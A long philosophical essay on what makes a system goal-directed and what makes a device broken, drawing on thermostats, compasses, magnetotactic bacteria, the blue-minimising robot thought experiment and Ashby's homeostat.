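The measure avoids the trivial goal of following the thermostat's own rule by letting the analyst choose functions of variables that exclude the system's own actions. For example, she can use the temperature of the room and leave out the position of the switch. Doubling all the values of the function does not change the score.

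This measure also handles a broken heater better than the maximisation criterion, which the broken heating system passed. If the room will cool whether the switch is open or closed, the goal of keeping it at 20 °C doesn't help us predict the switch's position. The score therefore falls to zero, as MacDermott and colleagues proved it must for any variable that a system cannot influence. However, the score drops from 1 to 0 even though the thermostat itself has not changed. A woodpecker drilling where there are no grubs also scores zero if we consider only the tree in front of it, although it is plainly looking for food.

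To apply the measure to a compass, someone first has to decide what else the needle could have done. If we say that a needle east of north can turn either way, its pull towards north is perfectly predictable and scores 1 bit, but if we say that the field leaves it only one option, there is nothing to predict and it scores zero. The objection that the needle really has no alternative applies equally to a working thermostat at 18 °C, since its coil has already closed the switch.

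### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Because of difficulties like this, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue mostly from a standard example in which a mouse moves through a grid towards some cheese. If someone removes the cheese, every path is equally good, and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. The mouse then scores zero for goal-directedness, but no behaviour could score higher, so the zero does not show that the mouse isn't after cheese.

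They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse's choices "affect" the outcome now depends on how the analyst decides to represent them. The mouse's goal is just as hard to identify. It might want this piece of cheese or any piece, or it might only want to stop being hungry. Similarly, a thermostat could be keeping the house at 20 °C, or the air around its sensor, or just its own coil in a certain shape. In the house with the new ovens, the air around the sensor was at a different temperature from the rest of the house.

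Looking inside the system may not help. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a goal has no unique signature inside a system, because many different arrangements can produce the same behaviour. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim, since it used only raw numbers from artificial tasks and a few types of classifier. Someone who knows a thermostat's model can find its set point in seconds, but Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a dial and a memory chip have no physical feature in common that would identify both as set points.

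Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings, but they claim that a score describes how well a system fits someone's model of it, not a property of the system itself.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* instead uses a system's organisation to determine whether it is an agent, and does not count the thermostat as one. It sets five minimum requirements: perception, intent, an ability to weigh what matters in the present situation, constraints on what the system may do, and feedback. A system that completely lacks any of these is not an agent, however capable it is in other ways. Feedback explains how a system pursues a target, but not how one target comes to matter rather than another. A thermostat has a sensor and takes part in a feedback loop, but it never has to decide whether warmth is what matters now.

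The scheme was designed for AI assistants that have to judge when to interrupt their users, and its author, João Dias Ferreira, presents it as theory without experimental results. Its verdict is clear largely because the answer is built into the definition. The scheme also concerns agents, and a system could have a goal without being an agent. Someone who thinks thermostats have goals can accept all five requirements and still say that a single, permanent target counts as a goal.

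The argument from the eye of the beholder does not show that goals aren't objective, because something can be relative and still be objective. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train might be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Once someone chooses what to measure the speed against, there is a right answer. Scores for goals may be similar. Two analysts who observe the same thermostat should get the same number of bits if they use the same list of possible actions and the same function.

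Samengo makes a related point with a thought experiment from physics. A tiny demon controls a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only from right to left. An observer who doesn't know about the demon could conclude that the gas "wants" to shrink into the left chamber, and would predict its behaviour well. If the demon stopped working on weekends, those predictions would fail every Saturday. The observer chooses where to draw the system's boundary and how simple a description to use, but she can't choose whether her predictions come true. Samengo concludes that the goal depends on both the observer and the world.

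Dennett imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything people do from the motions of particles, without thinking of anyone as having beliefs. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers. But unless they see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern that exists whether or not they look for it.

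Thermostats show a pattern of this kind on a small scale. Whether a house's thermostat uses a mercury switch, a microchip or gas-filled bellows, the temperature returns to the set point after someone shuts a window. A Martian who traced the atoms in each house separately would miss what the houses have in common. Missing the pattern in compass needles would be a much smaller oversight, because the law that predicts one needle already covers them all.

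It is less clear how much this pattern shows about a single thermostat. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that an explanation by beliefs and desires should bring out a unity that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. Its desire for food and its beliefs about how to get it unite these episodes. A household thermostat responds to one cue and has one way of warming the room, so its mechanism already explains everything that a goal would. On Bennett's condition, the pattern across all thermostats, though real, gives little reason to say that any one of them wants a warm room.

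McCarthy might have thought this too demanding. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he complained that philosophers destroy concepts like belief by insisting on a definition that works in every possible state of the world. He argued that such concepts have meaning only within approximate theories. This is a fair answer to some of the questions about the mouse and its cheese, since we can use what the mouse wants to trap it without settling them all.

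The approximate theory of a thermostat is easiest to apply while the thermostat is working. McCarthy considered one whose wires to the furnace had been cut, and asked whether it still knows that the room is too cold. He wanted to say that it does, because thinking of it this way might help whoever has to fix it. His excuse was that our language lets us distinguish a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts. We can't draw that distinction from the thermostat's present behaviour, because the same metal coil and switch, assembled by chance, would open and close at the same temperatures.

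## What makes a device broken rather than merely different?

A device malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, not when it merely does something else. A household thermostat with a jammed switch has malfunctioned, but if the switch jammed in a thermostat that had formed by chance, it would be odd to say that anything had broken.

### Five ordinary faults

In the earlier example, it is 5 °C outside, the heater could hold the room at 35 °C, and the switch closes at 19.5 °C and opens at 20.5 °C. If the contacts stick open, the coil still bends as the room cools, but no current reaches the heater. By the next day the room is about as cold as the air outside.

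A candle under a thermostat's sensing coil does not damage the thermostat. Suppose the flame keeps the air around the coil 6 °C warmer than the rest of the room. The switch then closes when the room cools to 13.5 °C and opens when it warms to 14.5 °C. The people in the room are cold, but the coil still cycles between 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C, as it did without the candle.

Suppose an electrician wires the heater backwards, so that it runs when the switch is open and stays off when the switch is closed. If the switch is closed when he restores the power, the heater stays off, the cold keeps the switch closed, and the room cools to 5 °C. If the switch is open, the heater runs, the warmth keeps the switch open, and the room heats up to 35 °C.

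A compass next to a piece of iron is undamaged, like the thermostat above the candle. If the iron adds an eastward field a quarter as strong as the horizontal part of the Earth's field, the needle settles about 14 degrees east of north, the angle whose tangent is ¼. A sailor who follows it for 10 miles ends up about 2.4 miles too far east.

Worse, a strong magnet can reverse the needle's own magnetism. The painted tip then swings to south and stays there. The torque at each angle is as large as before but acts in the opposite direction, so the tip returns to south as reliably as it once returned to north.

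| Fault | Where the system settles | A function it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts stuck open | Room at 5 °C | −(room temperature − 20)², since no other value is open to it |
| Candle under the sensor | Room at about 14 °C, coil at about 20 °C | −(coil temperature − 20)², roughly |
| Heater wired backwards | Room at 5 °C or 35 °C | (room temperature − 20)² |
| Iron beside the compass | 14° east of north | the cosine of the needle's angle from the combined field |
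| Needle magnetised backwards | South | −cos θ, where θ is the tip's angle from north |

### A new goal or a failure?

The last column is a problem for the maximisation criterion. A healthy needle maximises cos θ and a reversed one maximises −cos θ, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the tip points south. By that criterion, the reversed needle has the goal of pointing south and achieves it perfectly, so there is no failure to explain.

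The heating system behaves similarly. Reversing its wiring changes the sign of the function it maximises, and the new function has the same value, 225, at 5 °C and at 35 °C. The system maximises this function less well on a colder day. When it is 0 °C outside, a room that starts warm stays at 30 °C, where the function's value is 100, although it would be 400 at 0 °C. But the working thermostat also maximised its function only roughly.

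Adding plasticity and persistence doesn't distinguish a broken device from a working one. If someone opens a window in the overheated house and the room cools to 25 °C, the heater keeps running, and the room returns to 35 °C once the window is shut. Bedau raises this problem for anyone who counts every equilibrium system as goal-directed. Defective systems, he writes, "would be directed to the wrong goal", because they are plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state.

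A defender of the criterion could accept this and say that a broken device is simply one with a goal that people dislike. That is consistent, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the device. Defining breakage as a change in what the device maximises doesn't work, because turning a thermostat's dial from 20 °C to 16 °C changes what it maximises without breaking it. A compass that leaves the factory with its needle reversed is also defective, even though it has never maximised anything else. To call the needle's goal the wrong one, we need a standard that doesn't come from its behaviour.

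### The maker, the user and the dial

One obvious standard is what the maker intended. Compass makers intend the painted tip to point north, so a reversed needle is defective even if it left the factory that way. This standard applies less well to a thermostat that is wired backwards, because it still closes a circuit in the cold, as its maker intended. The mistake is in the house's wiring, so the relevant intention is the electrician's. The same wiring would be correct for a cooling unit, which should run when the room is hot. A thermostat near a candle and a compass near iron are not defective either, since both are doing what their makers built them to do, in places their makers did not have in mind.

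Another standard is the user's interest. It explains why the sailor has reason to complain about the compass, no matter who made it or how well it was made. But this standard varies from one user to the next. Someone looking for nails in a plaster wall can slide a compass along it and watch for the needle to twitch, so a needle that iron could not deflect would be useless to him. And a sailor who knows that her needle is reversed can steer by the other end as well as she did before.

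These verdicts seem right about whether a device is useful, but wrong about whether it is broken. If a heating thermostat's contacts stick open in July, nobody in the house is worse off until October, but the contacts are broken all summer. Bedau's proposal that goals depend on what is of value to someone would have to account for such cases if it were also meant to explain malfunction.

The thermostat also contains its own standard, the set point. This is attractive because it doesn't depend on what anyone wants at the moment. When the contacts stick open in winter, or the wiring is backwards, the coil's temperature moves away from the set point and stays away. But a gap between the two is not the same as a malfunction. On the night at −15 °C, the room stays 5 degrees too cold although every part works. In July the contacts are stuck, but there is no gap that heating could close. And with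 the candle in place, the coil stays close to 20 °C, so by this standard nothing is wrong even though the household is cold.

The set point can also be wrong. Suppose the knob slips on its shaft, so that the pointer is at 20 °C when the switch operates around 15 °C. The room stays near 15 °C, which matches the setting inside the mechanism. The number on the dial does nothing in the mechanism and is there for people to read, so calling it the real set point relies again on the maker and the user. And if failing means not matching a set point, a compass could never fail, because it has no set point.

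### What earlier thermostats did

Millikan (1989) argues in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that theories based on present behaviour or structure fail to account for defective things. A can opener that will not open a can, however hard anyone forces it, is still a can opener, and a diseased heart that cannot pump is still supposed to pump. Resemblance to working examples does not explain this, since driftwood shaped like an oar is not a defective oar, and a can opener built on a new principle may look like no earlier one and still be a can opener that doesn't work. Millikan also distinguishes defective members of a category from borderline ones. A monograph, for example, may be a borderline book without being a defective one.

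For Millikan, a thing's history determines what it is supposed to do, which she calls its "proper function". Roughly, a thing can get one in two ways. First, it may be a copy of earlier things that did a certain job, and exist because they did that job. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped to spread the genes for hearts. Second, it may be made by something that has its own proper function and normally performs it by making things of this kind. Millikan holds that people's intentions have proper functions, so a new invention can get one from its inventor's plan before any example has worked.

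A household thermostat probably qualifies both by its history and by its maker's intention. Factories keep copying the design because earlier copies kept houses warm, and the maker of the original wanted that result. The maker's intention is therefore part of the history rather than a competing explanation. The contacts stuck open in July count as malfunctioning, since they are in the thermostat because of what earlier contacts did.

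To explain the candle and the iron, we also need the idea of normal conditions. Every description of what a device does leaves some conditions unstated. Millikan's desk lamp lights up when someone presses the switch, but not when it is under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Millikan concludes that normal conditions must be something like those a thing's ancestors were in when their behaviour actually helped them survive. Defining them as the conditions in which the device works properly would be circular. They can't be average conditions either. If someone threw every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space, the average conditions for a mouse would be those of outer space, and Amos would mainly be disposed to explode in them.

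This standard describes the two undamaged devices better than any other. Ships carried earlier compasses because they pointed north when no iron was nearby. A compass next to iron isn't broken, but it is outside the conditions in which compasses have done their job. The same is true of the thermostat above the candle. A compass with a reversed needle is broken because it points south even when no iron is nearby.

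| Fault | Maker's intention | User's interest | History | Set point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts stuck open | Defect | Failure in winter, none in July | Defect | Gap in winter, none in July |
| Candle under the sensor | Device sound, wrong place | Failure | Device sound, conditions not normal | No gap |
| Heater wired backwards | Thermostat sound, installation defective | Failure | Thermostat sound, installation defective | Gap |
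| Iron beside the compass | Device sound, wrong place | Failure for a sailor, success for someone seeking nails | Device sound, conditions not normal | No set point |
| Needle magnetised backwards | Defect | Failure, unless the user knows | Defect | No set point |

People often group Millikan with the philosopher Larry Wright, who also explained purposes by asking why a thing is there, but she denies that their accounts of function overlap at all. In the formula she quotes from his 1976 book, a system does something for the sake of a goal if the behaviour tends to bring the goal about and occurs because of that tendency. A thermostat wired backwards does not fit this formula, since closing its switch in the cold no longer tends to warm the room. Wright allowed looser readings, such as behaviour of a type that brings the goal about. Millikan objects that failed attempts then count as purposive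 only by courtesy, and that any threshold for how strong the tendency must be would be arbitrary. If half the electricians in a town wired their thermostats backwards, it would be unclear whether closing the switch was still the type of behaviour that warms rooms.

Wright held that a part of a body is there because it does something, and he denied that this was shorthand for what similar parts had done in the past. Millikan reasonably asks how a truth about the present could cause anything else to be the case now. Thermostat contacts that corroded last week conduct nothing, so what they do now cannot explain how they got into the house.

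Some philosophers define a part's function without appealing to its history. One such account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), identifies the function with what the part contributes to a larger system's behaviour. Stuck contacts contribute nothing to the heating, so this account has difficulty explaining why they are broken. Some of its defenders treat malfunction as statistically unusual behaviour, which works for one reversed needle among thousands. But if a factory magnetised all its needles backwards and no other compasses were left, pointing south would be usual and the needles would still be defective. Millikan makes the same point about courtship. A typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate, but attracting one is still what the display is for.

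The history account also has an awkward consequence. Millikan imagines that scattered molecules come together by accident and form an exact double of a living person. On her account, the double's heart is not supposed to pump blood, and no part of the double could be defective, because none of it has the right history. She compares the heart to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. In her view, present behaviour is a reliable sign of purpose but not what gives a thing its purpose, just as turning litmus paper red is a reliable sign of an acid but not what makes it an acid.

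Many people will find this hard to accept about the double. If its heart stopped, the double would die, and it would be natural to say that something had gone wrong with it. It is much easier to accept that nothing has gone wrong with a thermostat that formed by chance, which is no worse off when its switch jams. This suggests that our judgements about the heart combine the idea that it has stopped doing what hearts are for with the idea that its owner is worse off.

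What a device is for also depends on which part of its history counts. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives the example of a penguin's flippers, which are descended from wings but are not for flying, and mentions versions of the theory on which only recent selection counts. A compass's function could change in the same way. If a factory kept one model of compass in production only because builders bought it to find nails, then after some years finding iron would be at least one of the things it was for, though nobody could give the date on which this became true.

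### Bacteria with a compass inside

Dretske looked for an example of failure in nature, where no maker or user supplies the standard. He needed one because if a mental state means whatever causes it, it can never be mistaken. In the encyclopaedia's example, Joan sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat in front of her. If foxes can cause this state, then on this view it must mean "a cat or a small fox", and Joan is right. The position of a thermostat's coil would similarly mean "a warm room or a candle". *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises this problem for researchers who hope to infer an AI system's goals from its physical states.

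Dretske's solution was that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, since a thing can fail to perform its function. His example was bacteria that contain tiny magnetic crystals. In *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria*, Kirschvink writes that the crystals line the bacteria up with the Earth's field "like a 3-dimensional compass". These bacteria live where mud meets water, in places with little oxygen. If something stirs up the mud, those in the northern hemisphere swim towards magnetic north. The field there slopes down into the ground, so following it takes them back to the mud and away from the oxygen that would poison them.

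A bar magnet held above the water can lead bacteria that navigate by the magnetic field upwards to their deaths. Moving them from the northern hemisphere to the southern can also kill them, because the field there slopes upwards towards the north, and bacteria that kept following it would swim up into the oxygen.

Dretske saw that this apparent mistake might not be one. If the crystals' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, they have misled the bacteria, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. The history of the species does not obviously favour either description, because bacteria that found the safe water did so by following the field. Unlike the reversed compass needle, the crystals have no maker who could say what they are for.

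A second way of finding safe water, such as sensing light and swimming towards the dark, would not settle the matter. The bacteria's inner state might then have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light", and it would still be correct in the wrong hemisphere. Dretske therefore proposed in 1986 that a creature could represent the thing itself only if it could learn any number of new ways to detect it, since no fixed list of cues could then be what it represents instead. This requirement is stricter than Dennett's, which called for many connections to the world but not an unlimited number. It also seems to rule out mistakes in senses that an animal has from birth, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

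Millikan replies by asking what the signal is for. She looks at whatever uses a signal, which she calls its consumer, and asks what had to be true for the consumer to do its job on the occasions that helped it survive. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers only when there was danger, so the splash is about danger, even if most splashes are false alarms. DeLancey's *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* applies this to the bacteria. The magnetic field turns the crystals, not oxygen, but knowing where north is would not help a bacterium. The crystals helped bacteria by steering them out of oxygen-rich water, so the signal amounts to "this way is away from the poisonous oxygen", which is false in the wrong hemisphere.

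For Dretske, a state indicates something only if, given the state and certain background conditions, that thing is certain to be there. Millikan (2021) denies that indicating in this sense could be anything's function. In her view, a signal only needs to have been right often enough to benefit its users.

Critics have replied that Millikan's method makes signals too specific. A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark moving objects, and on her account its visual signal means "food". But eating a fly did frogs no good if the fly was infected or a crow was standing nearby, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan answers that for the signal to mean this, the frog's eyes would have to respond to something that carries information about infections and crows, and they don't. The same reasoning may undermine her account of the bacteria, because their crystals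 don't respond to anything that distinguishes the Earth's magnetic field from a bar magnet's.

It is also doubtful whether the bacteria have a signal at all. The crystals turn the whole cell, as the field turns a needle, and dead cells line up just as live ones do. No separate part detects which way the crystals point and then steers the cell. But the history account of failure still applies, because crystals can have the function of getting a cell to safety without representing safety. On that account, a bacterium in the wrong hemisphere is like the compass beside the iron, which is not broken but is outside its normal conditions. A brief, strong magnetic pulse can reverse the polarity of a bacterium's crystals so that it swims south. That bacterium is like the reversed needle, except that its life may depend on the direction.

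In 2006, biologists described a bacterium from New England that swims south when there is plenty of oxygen, although it lives in the northern hemisphere. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) reports that they nicknamed it the barbell for its appearance. Swimming south should take the barbell up towards the oxygen. Its direction alone doesn't show whether something is wrong with it or whether it benefits from swimming south in some unidentified way. Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* treats the discovery as a challenge to the accepted theory of what magnetic steering achieves. That seems a better response to an entire population than calling it broken. Cases like this show that a standard based on history is hard to apply when the history is hard to find out.

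### The sensor or the room?

The candle raises Dretske's problem again. With the candle there, the thermostat fails by 6 degrees if its goal is to keep the room near 20 °C, but it doesn't fail if its goal is to keep its coil near that temperature.

In *Locality of goals*, Adam Shimi (2020) calls a goal more local the less far one has to look from the system to check whether it has been achieved. "My sensor reaches the number 23" is about as local as a goal can be. Keeping the room at 23 °C is less local, and preventing every death from cancer in the world is far less local. Shimi suggests drawing the smallest ball around the system that contains everything one needs to check, and making locality inversely proportional to the ball's radius. If checking the coil takes a radius of 2 centimetres and checking the room takes 4 metres, the goal about the coil is 200 times as local.

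Shimi assigns a simple thermostat the local goal, a goal about its input. He draws on Dennett's point that the same unit could regulate a water tank, so nothing in it is about rooms. He adds that "wireheading" would satisfy such a goal, which means producing the right reading directly instead of the state of the world that normally goes with it. A candle under the thermostat's sensor does this by producing the right reading without warming the room.

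Readers of his post found problems with the measure. One asked whose search counts, since an observer could check a system's success nearby while the system itself had to consult a memory 200 miles away. The same reader pointed out that cutting the room into four and sending each piece to a different galaxy would make a modest goal about its temperature one of the least local imaginable. He suspected that the numbers would reduce to two classes, goals about the environment and goals about everything else. Those two classes are enough for the thermostat, and the figure of 200 adds little.

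He also doubted that any goals are about the environment, because a system can check only its inputs, its outputs and its own internal state. This goes too far. A woman who wants a warm room also depends on what she can feel and read. But if she is shivering while the thermometer shows 20 °C, and then notices the candle, she moves it. She treats the reading as evidence about the room, and she can find out that it was bad evidence.

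The thermostat's behaviour does not settle which goal it has. A device whose goal was the room's temperature, but which had only one coil to measure it with, would switch at the same moments with the candle there. A device whose goal was the coil's temperature might light a candle if it could, but the thermostat can't. A candle big enough to warm the coil by 20 degrees would keep the heater off for good, and with the room at 5 °C the coil would be at 25 °C. The thermostat would then fail by both standards, because it can't cool the coil and it can't warm the room while the heater is off.

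Whether the candle makes the thermostat fail depends on whether we judge by the set point or by the history of thermostats. The set point is a position of the coil, and the candle leaves the coil in that position, so by that standard nothing has failed. But factories went on making thermostats because they kept rooms warm, and by that standard the candle causes a failure. This history is a reason to say that the thermostat is *for* keeping the room warm. It is a weaker reason to say that a warm room is the thermostat's own goal, because the history took place in other people's houses, and this thermostat would switch in the same way without it.

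## Why does a broken device not correct itself?

A broken thermostat does nothing different when the room stays cold, though one might expect it to if it is for keeping the room warm. A compass needle that points the wrong way doesn't correct itself either. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) uses an imaginary robot to argue that a machine like this never had a goal.

### The blue-minimising robot

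The robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret. Its program moves it forward a fixed distance, sweeps the camera around and measures the average amount of blue in the image. If the blue passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the place where the blue appeared and continues. Someone who watched it for a while would probably conclude that its goal was to rid the world of blue objects. Perhaps a hospital built it to destroy cancer cells marked with blue dye.

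Alexander then sends the robot into a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. To reduce the amount of blue in the room, the robot would have to destroy the projector, but it doesn't fire at the projector because the projector is grey. It fires through the hologram, without effect, every time it enters the room.

Next, someone puts a colour-inverting lens over the camera, so that blue looks yellow and yellow looks blue. The robot does nothing to stop this, and afterwards it shoots at yellow objects. Its program contains no instruction to protect the camera or allow for new lenses.

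Alexander also imagines adding a side module with human-level intelligence. This mind would know what a hologram is and would notice that the colours had changed. If it had believed it was on a quest against blue, it might be horrified, but the laser would keep firing at yellow things. One reader asked whether this meant two programs that never interact. That seems right, and it shows that knowing about a failure does not correct it unless the knowledge can change what the machine does.

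Alexander concludes that it was a mistake to call the robot a blue-minimiser. He writes that it simply executes its program and "is not maximizing or minimizing anything". The goal belonged to its builders and was lost when they turned it into code. One could invent a more complicated goal, such as minimising whatever the camera registers as blue except for holograms, but he compares this to overfitting a curve. His conclusion is too strong if taken literally, because every system maximises some function, but he is right to reject a goal fitted to the behaviour afterwards.

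### A reply from control theory

In the longest reply in the comments, a reader whom others call Richard argued that describing the robot's program doesn't remove its goal, just as describing its atoms wouldn't. Physics explains rainbows without making them disappear, and he thought control theory does the same for goals. In his account, the robot controls the number of blue objects, the target is zero, and firing the laser reduces the gap. If the robot met blue objects that a laser couldn't harm, it would be a control system facing a disturbance too strong for it.

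Alexander answered that the program has no variable for the number of blue objects, only a stimulus, seeing blue, and a response, firing. He also proposed testing whether a robot resists being reprogrammed. A robot with the goal of killing terrorists would resist a hacker who tried to reprogram it to make cars, since that would leave more terrorists alive, but the blue robot would let anyone change its program.

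Richard then discussed the thermostat. Someone who takes it off the wall can set its sensor to any temperature and watch the switch respond, so it looks like a pure stimulus-response device. When it is on the wall, she can't set the sensor's temperature freely, because the heating affects the sensor too. If she puts a candle next to the sensor, the rest of the room cools, and an observer who didn't know about the thermostat would have to conclude that the candle caused the cooling.

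Alexander accepted this description of the thermostat but still thought that the robot only responds to stimuli. But the robot's action, like the thermostat's, can affect what it senses next, since the camera picks up less blue after a successful shot. In the room with the hologram, the shot doesn't change what reaches the camera, just as closing the switch doesn't change anything at the coil when the heater is dead. Each device is part of a feedback loop only while its actions affect what it senses. One difference still supports Alexander's view. The thermostat keeps the heater on until the air at its sensor is warm, whereas the robot fires and moves on whether or not the shot worked.

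Alexander's test with the hacker is too strict, because a man who wants a beer has a goal even if he wouldn't resist a friend who talked him into tea. But Richard's account has trouble with the lens. Once the lens is in place, shooting removes yellow objects and the loop works as well as it did before, so, as with the reversed compass needle, there is no failure to explain.

### Two kinds of correction

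A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. It does not correct its own sensing, wiring or switching rule, which would take a second loop. Second-order feedback is feedback that monitors a control loop's own success and changes the loop when it fails. It needs four things:

- *A measure of success that survives the fault.* A coil in a house with a dead heater still registers the cold. A coil above a candle does not, so a second loop that relied on the same coil would find nothing to correct.
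- *A way to detect failure.* Something has to respond to a large or lasting error differently from the way the first loop responds to an ordinary one.
- *Alternatives.* The device must have another setting, connection or heater that it can use.
- *A way to keep what works.* The changes have to stop once the measure of success is back within its limits.

An ordinary thermostat has the first of these for some faults and lacks the rest. Its switch is closed whether the coil is at 19 °C or 5 °C, so a room that has been freezing for a week affects it in the same way as one that cooled a minute ago. A compass needle has none of the four. The intelligent version of Alexander's robot would have a measure of success and could detect failure, but it could not put any alternative into effect.

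### Ashby's homeostat

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine with all four, called the homeostat. *The Thinking Machine* (Haug, 2016) describes Ashby as a central figure in post-war British cybernetics and the homeostat as a machine that could adapt itself to its environment. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby wanted to explain how a purely mechanical nervous system could change its behaviour for the better. His example was a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the fire, spit at it or dab at it with a paw, but it eventually learns to sit at a comfortable distance.

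The homeostat had four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. As a magnet turned, a wire attached to it moved through a trough of water with an electrode at each end and picked up a voltage that depended on its position. The unit turned this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's angle from the centre. The current went to coils beside the other magnets, so each magnet pushed on all the others. The current could also go back to the unit's own magnet.

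With some settings of the connections, the magnets returned to the centre whenever anyone moved them, but with others a small push made them swing away faster and faster.

Each unit also had a rotary switch with 25 positions. Each position set the direction and strength of the unit's incoming currents, using values Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The four switches gave 390,625 (25⁴) combinations. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch moved one position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back.

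Ashby called the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to stay alive, such as body temperature, "essential variables". In the homeostat, the essential variables are the angles of the magnets, and the limit is 45 degrees. The magnet's angle measures success, the relay detects failure, and the switch supplies alternative settings. The machine keeps a setting that works because the switch stops moving once the magnet is back inside the limit. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

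### One run, step by step

In the simplest run, a single unit fed its current back to its own magnet through its switch. Leaving out the magnet's inertia, one can describe this with the equation

rate of change of the angle = s × w × angle,

where w is the value at the switch's current position and s is +1 or −1, depending on which way round the operator has connected the wires. If s × w is negative, the magnet returns to the centre. If it is positive, the magnet runs away. The recording that Ashby published shows the following sequence:

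1. The operator pushes the magnet aside and it returns, so s × w is negative. Suppose that s is +1 and w is −0.5 per second.
2. The operator reverses the connection, and s becomes −1. Now s × w is +0.5, and a deviation of 2 degrees would grow to 45 degrees in about 6 seconds.
3. The magnet passes the limit, the relay closes and the switch moves to its next position. This one happens to have a positive w, so s × w is negative again and the magnet returns.
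4. The operator pushes the magnet once more, and it comes back.
5. The operator reverses the connection a second time, which restores the original wiring. The magnet runs away again, because the switch is now in a position that suits the reversed wiring.
6. The switch moves through three positions that all fail. The fourth works, and the magnet returns to the centre.

If half the positions had one sign and half had the other, in random order, the switch would need at least four moves about one time in eight.

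The fifth step may look odd, since the operator had only undone his own interference. But the homeostat keeps the first arrangement that works under present conditions rather than returning to an original design, so removing a fault can disrupt it as much as the fault did. Ashby showed this in another run by joining two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The system became unstable, its switches moved and it settled. When the operator gently lifted the fibre away, it became unstable again.

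In a run with two units, the operator reversed the first unit's effect on the second. The machine settled only after a switch reversed the second unit's effect on the first, which made up for the operator's reversal without undoing it.

Ashby compared the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot, which keeps the wings level by moving the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that make an aeroplane roll. If a mechanic connects the ailerons backwards, an ordinary automatic pilot makes every roll worse "and would persist in its wrong action to the very end". A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but it would then change its connections until the plane levelled out. People learn to cope with reversals too. To centre an object that appears on the right under a compound microscope, a student has to push the slide further to the right. She is clumsy at first but gets used to it in a few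 days.

Ashby thought nervous systems use the same principle. He cited an experiment by Marina, who cut two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eyeball and reattached them in crossed positions. After the wound healed, the monkey's eyes still moved together. The homeostat shows that a machine can compensate for a reversal without instructions for that particular fault, but not that the monkey's brain did so by searching at random.

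### What the homeostat cannot do

Ashby acknowledged that his machine has no memory of earlier successes. If it adapts to one environment, then to another, and then returns to the first, it has to search all over again. He also noted that its trials need the right timing. A switch that moves too soon may abandon a good setting before the magnet has had time to return, and one that moves too late may allow serious damage.

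Ashby's machine also fails against sudden dangers. He imagined connecting it to a powerful spring that would drag the magnets away as soon as the machine reached a certain state. The magnets could approach that state without coming near the 45-degree limit, so the machine would change nothing until it was too late.

The most serious limit is time. Suppose that each setting has a one in ten chance of working in a given environment, and that the machine needs a single setting that works in N environments. The chance of success on each trial is then 1 in 10ᴺ. If a search for one environment takes a second on average, the time for N environments is

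t = (1/10) × 10ᴺ seconds.

Three environments take 100 seconds, and twenty take about 3.2 billion centuries. A machine with many interacting parts has the same problem, and Ashby thought that a homeostat as complex as a brain would have practically no chance of settling. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle later put a simulated homeostat into a simulated robot and also found that settling took longer with more units.

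A household thermostat built on the same plan has a further difficulty. Suppose it reverses its output once an hour for as long as the room is more than 4 °C from the set point. This corrects the fault when the electrician has wired the heater backwards. But on the night at −15 °C, when continuous heating leaves the room at 15 °C, the second loop would treat the shortfall as a fault and switch the heater off, then on again an hour later, and so on. With the heater running half the time, the room would drift down to about 0 °C. The thermostat should have kept its original setting, which was the best one available.

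### Comparing prediction with measurement

To avoid mistakes of this kind, a controller needs information about how the room should behave. In fault-tolerant control, engineers supply this as a mathematical model of the system. The controller calculates what its sensors should register if every part works, compares this with the actual readings, and reconfigures itself if the two differ by too much. If an aircraft's control surface jams, for example, the controller might use the other surfaces to produce the same turn.

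Take the familiar room on a day at 5 °C. The switch closes at 19.5 °C. If the heater works, the room should be at about 20.0 °C ten minutes later, but if the heater is dead, it will be at about 19.0 °C. After t hours, the gap between prediction and measurement is

30 × (1 − e^(−t/5)) degrees.

The gap between the predicted and measured temperatures reaches half a degree after about five minutes, so a controller with its alarm set at half a degree could turn on a spare heater long before anyone felt cold. On the night at −15 °C, it would not turn on the spare heater, because its model would predict a room at 15 °C.

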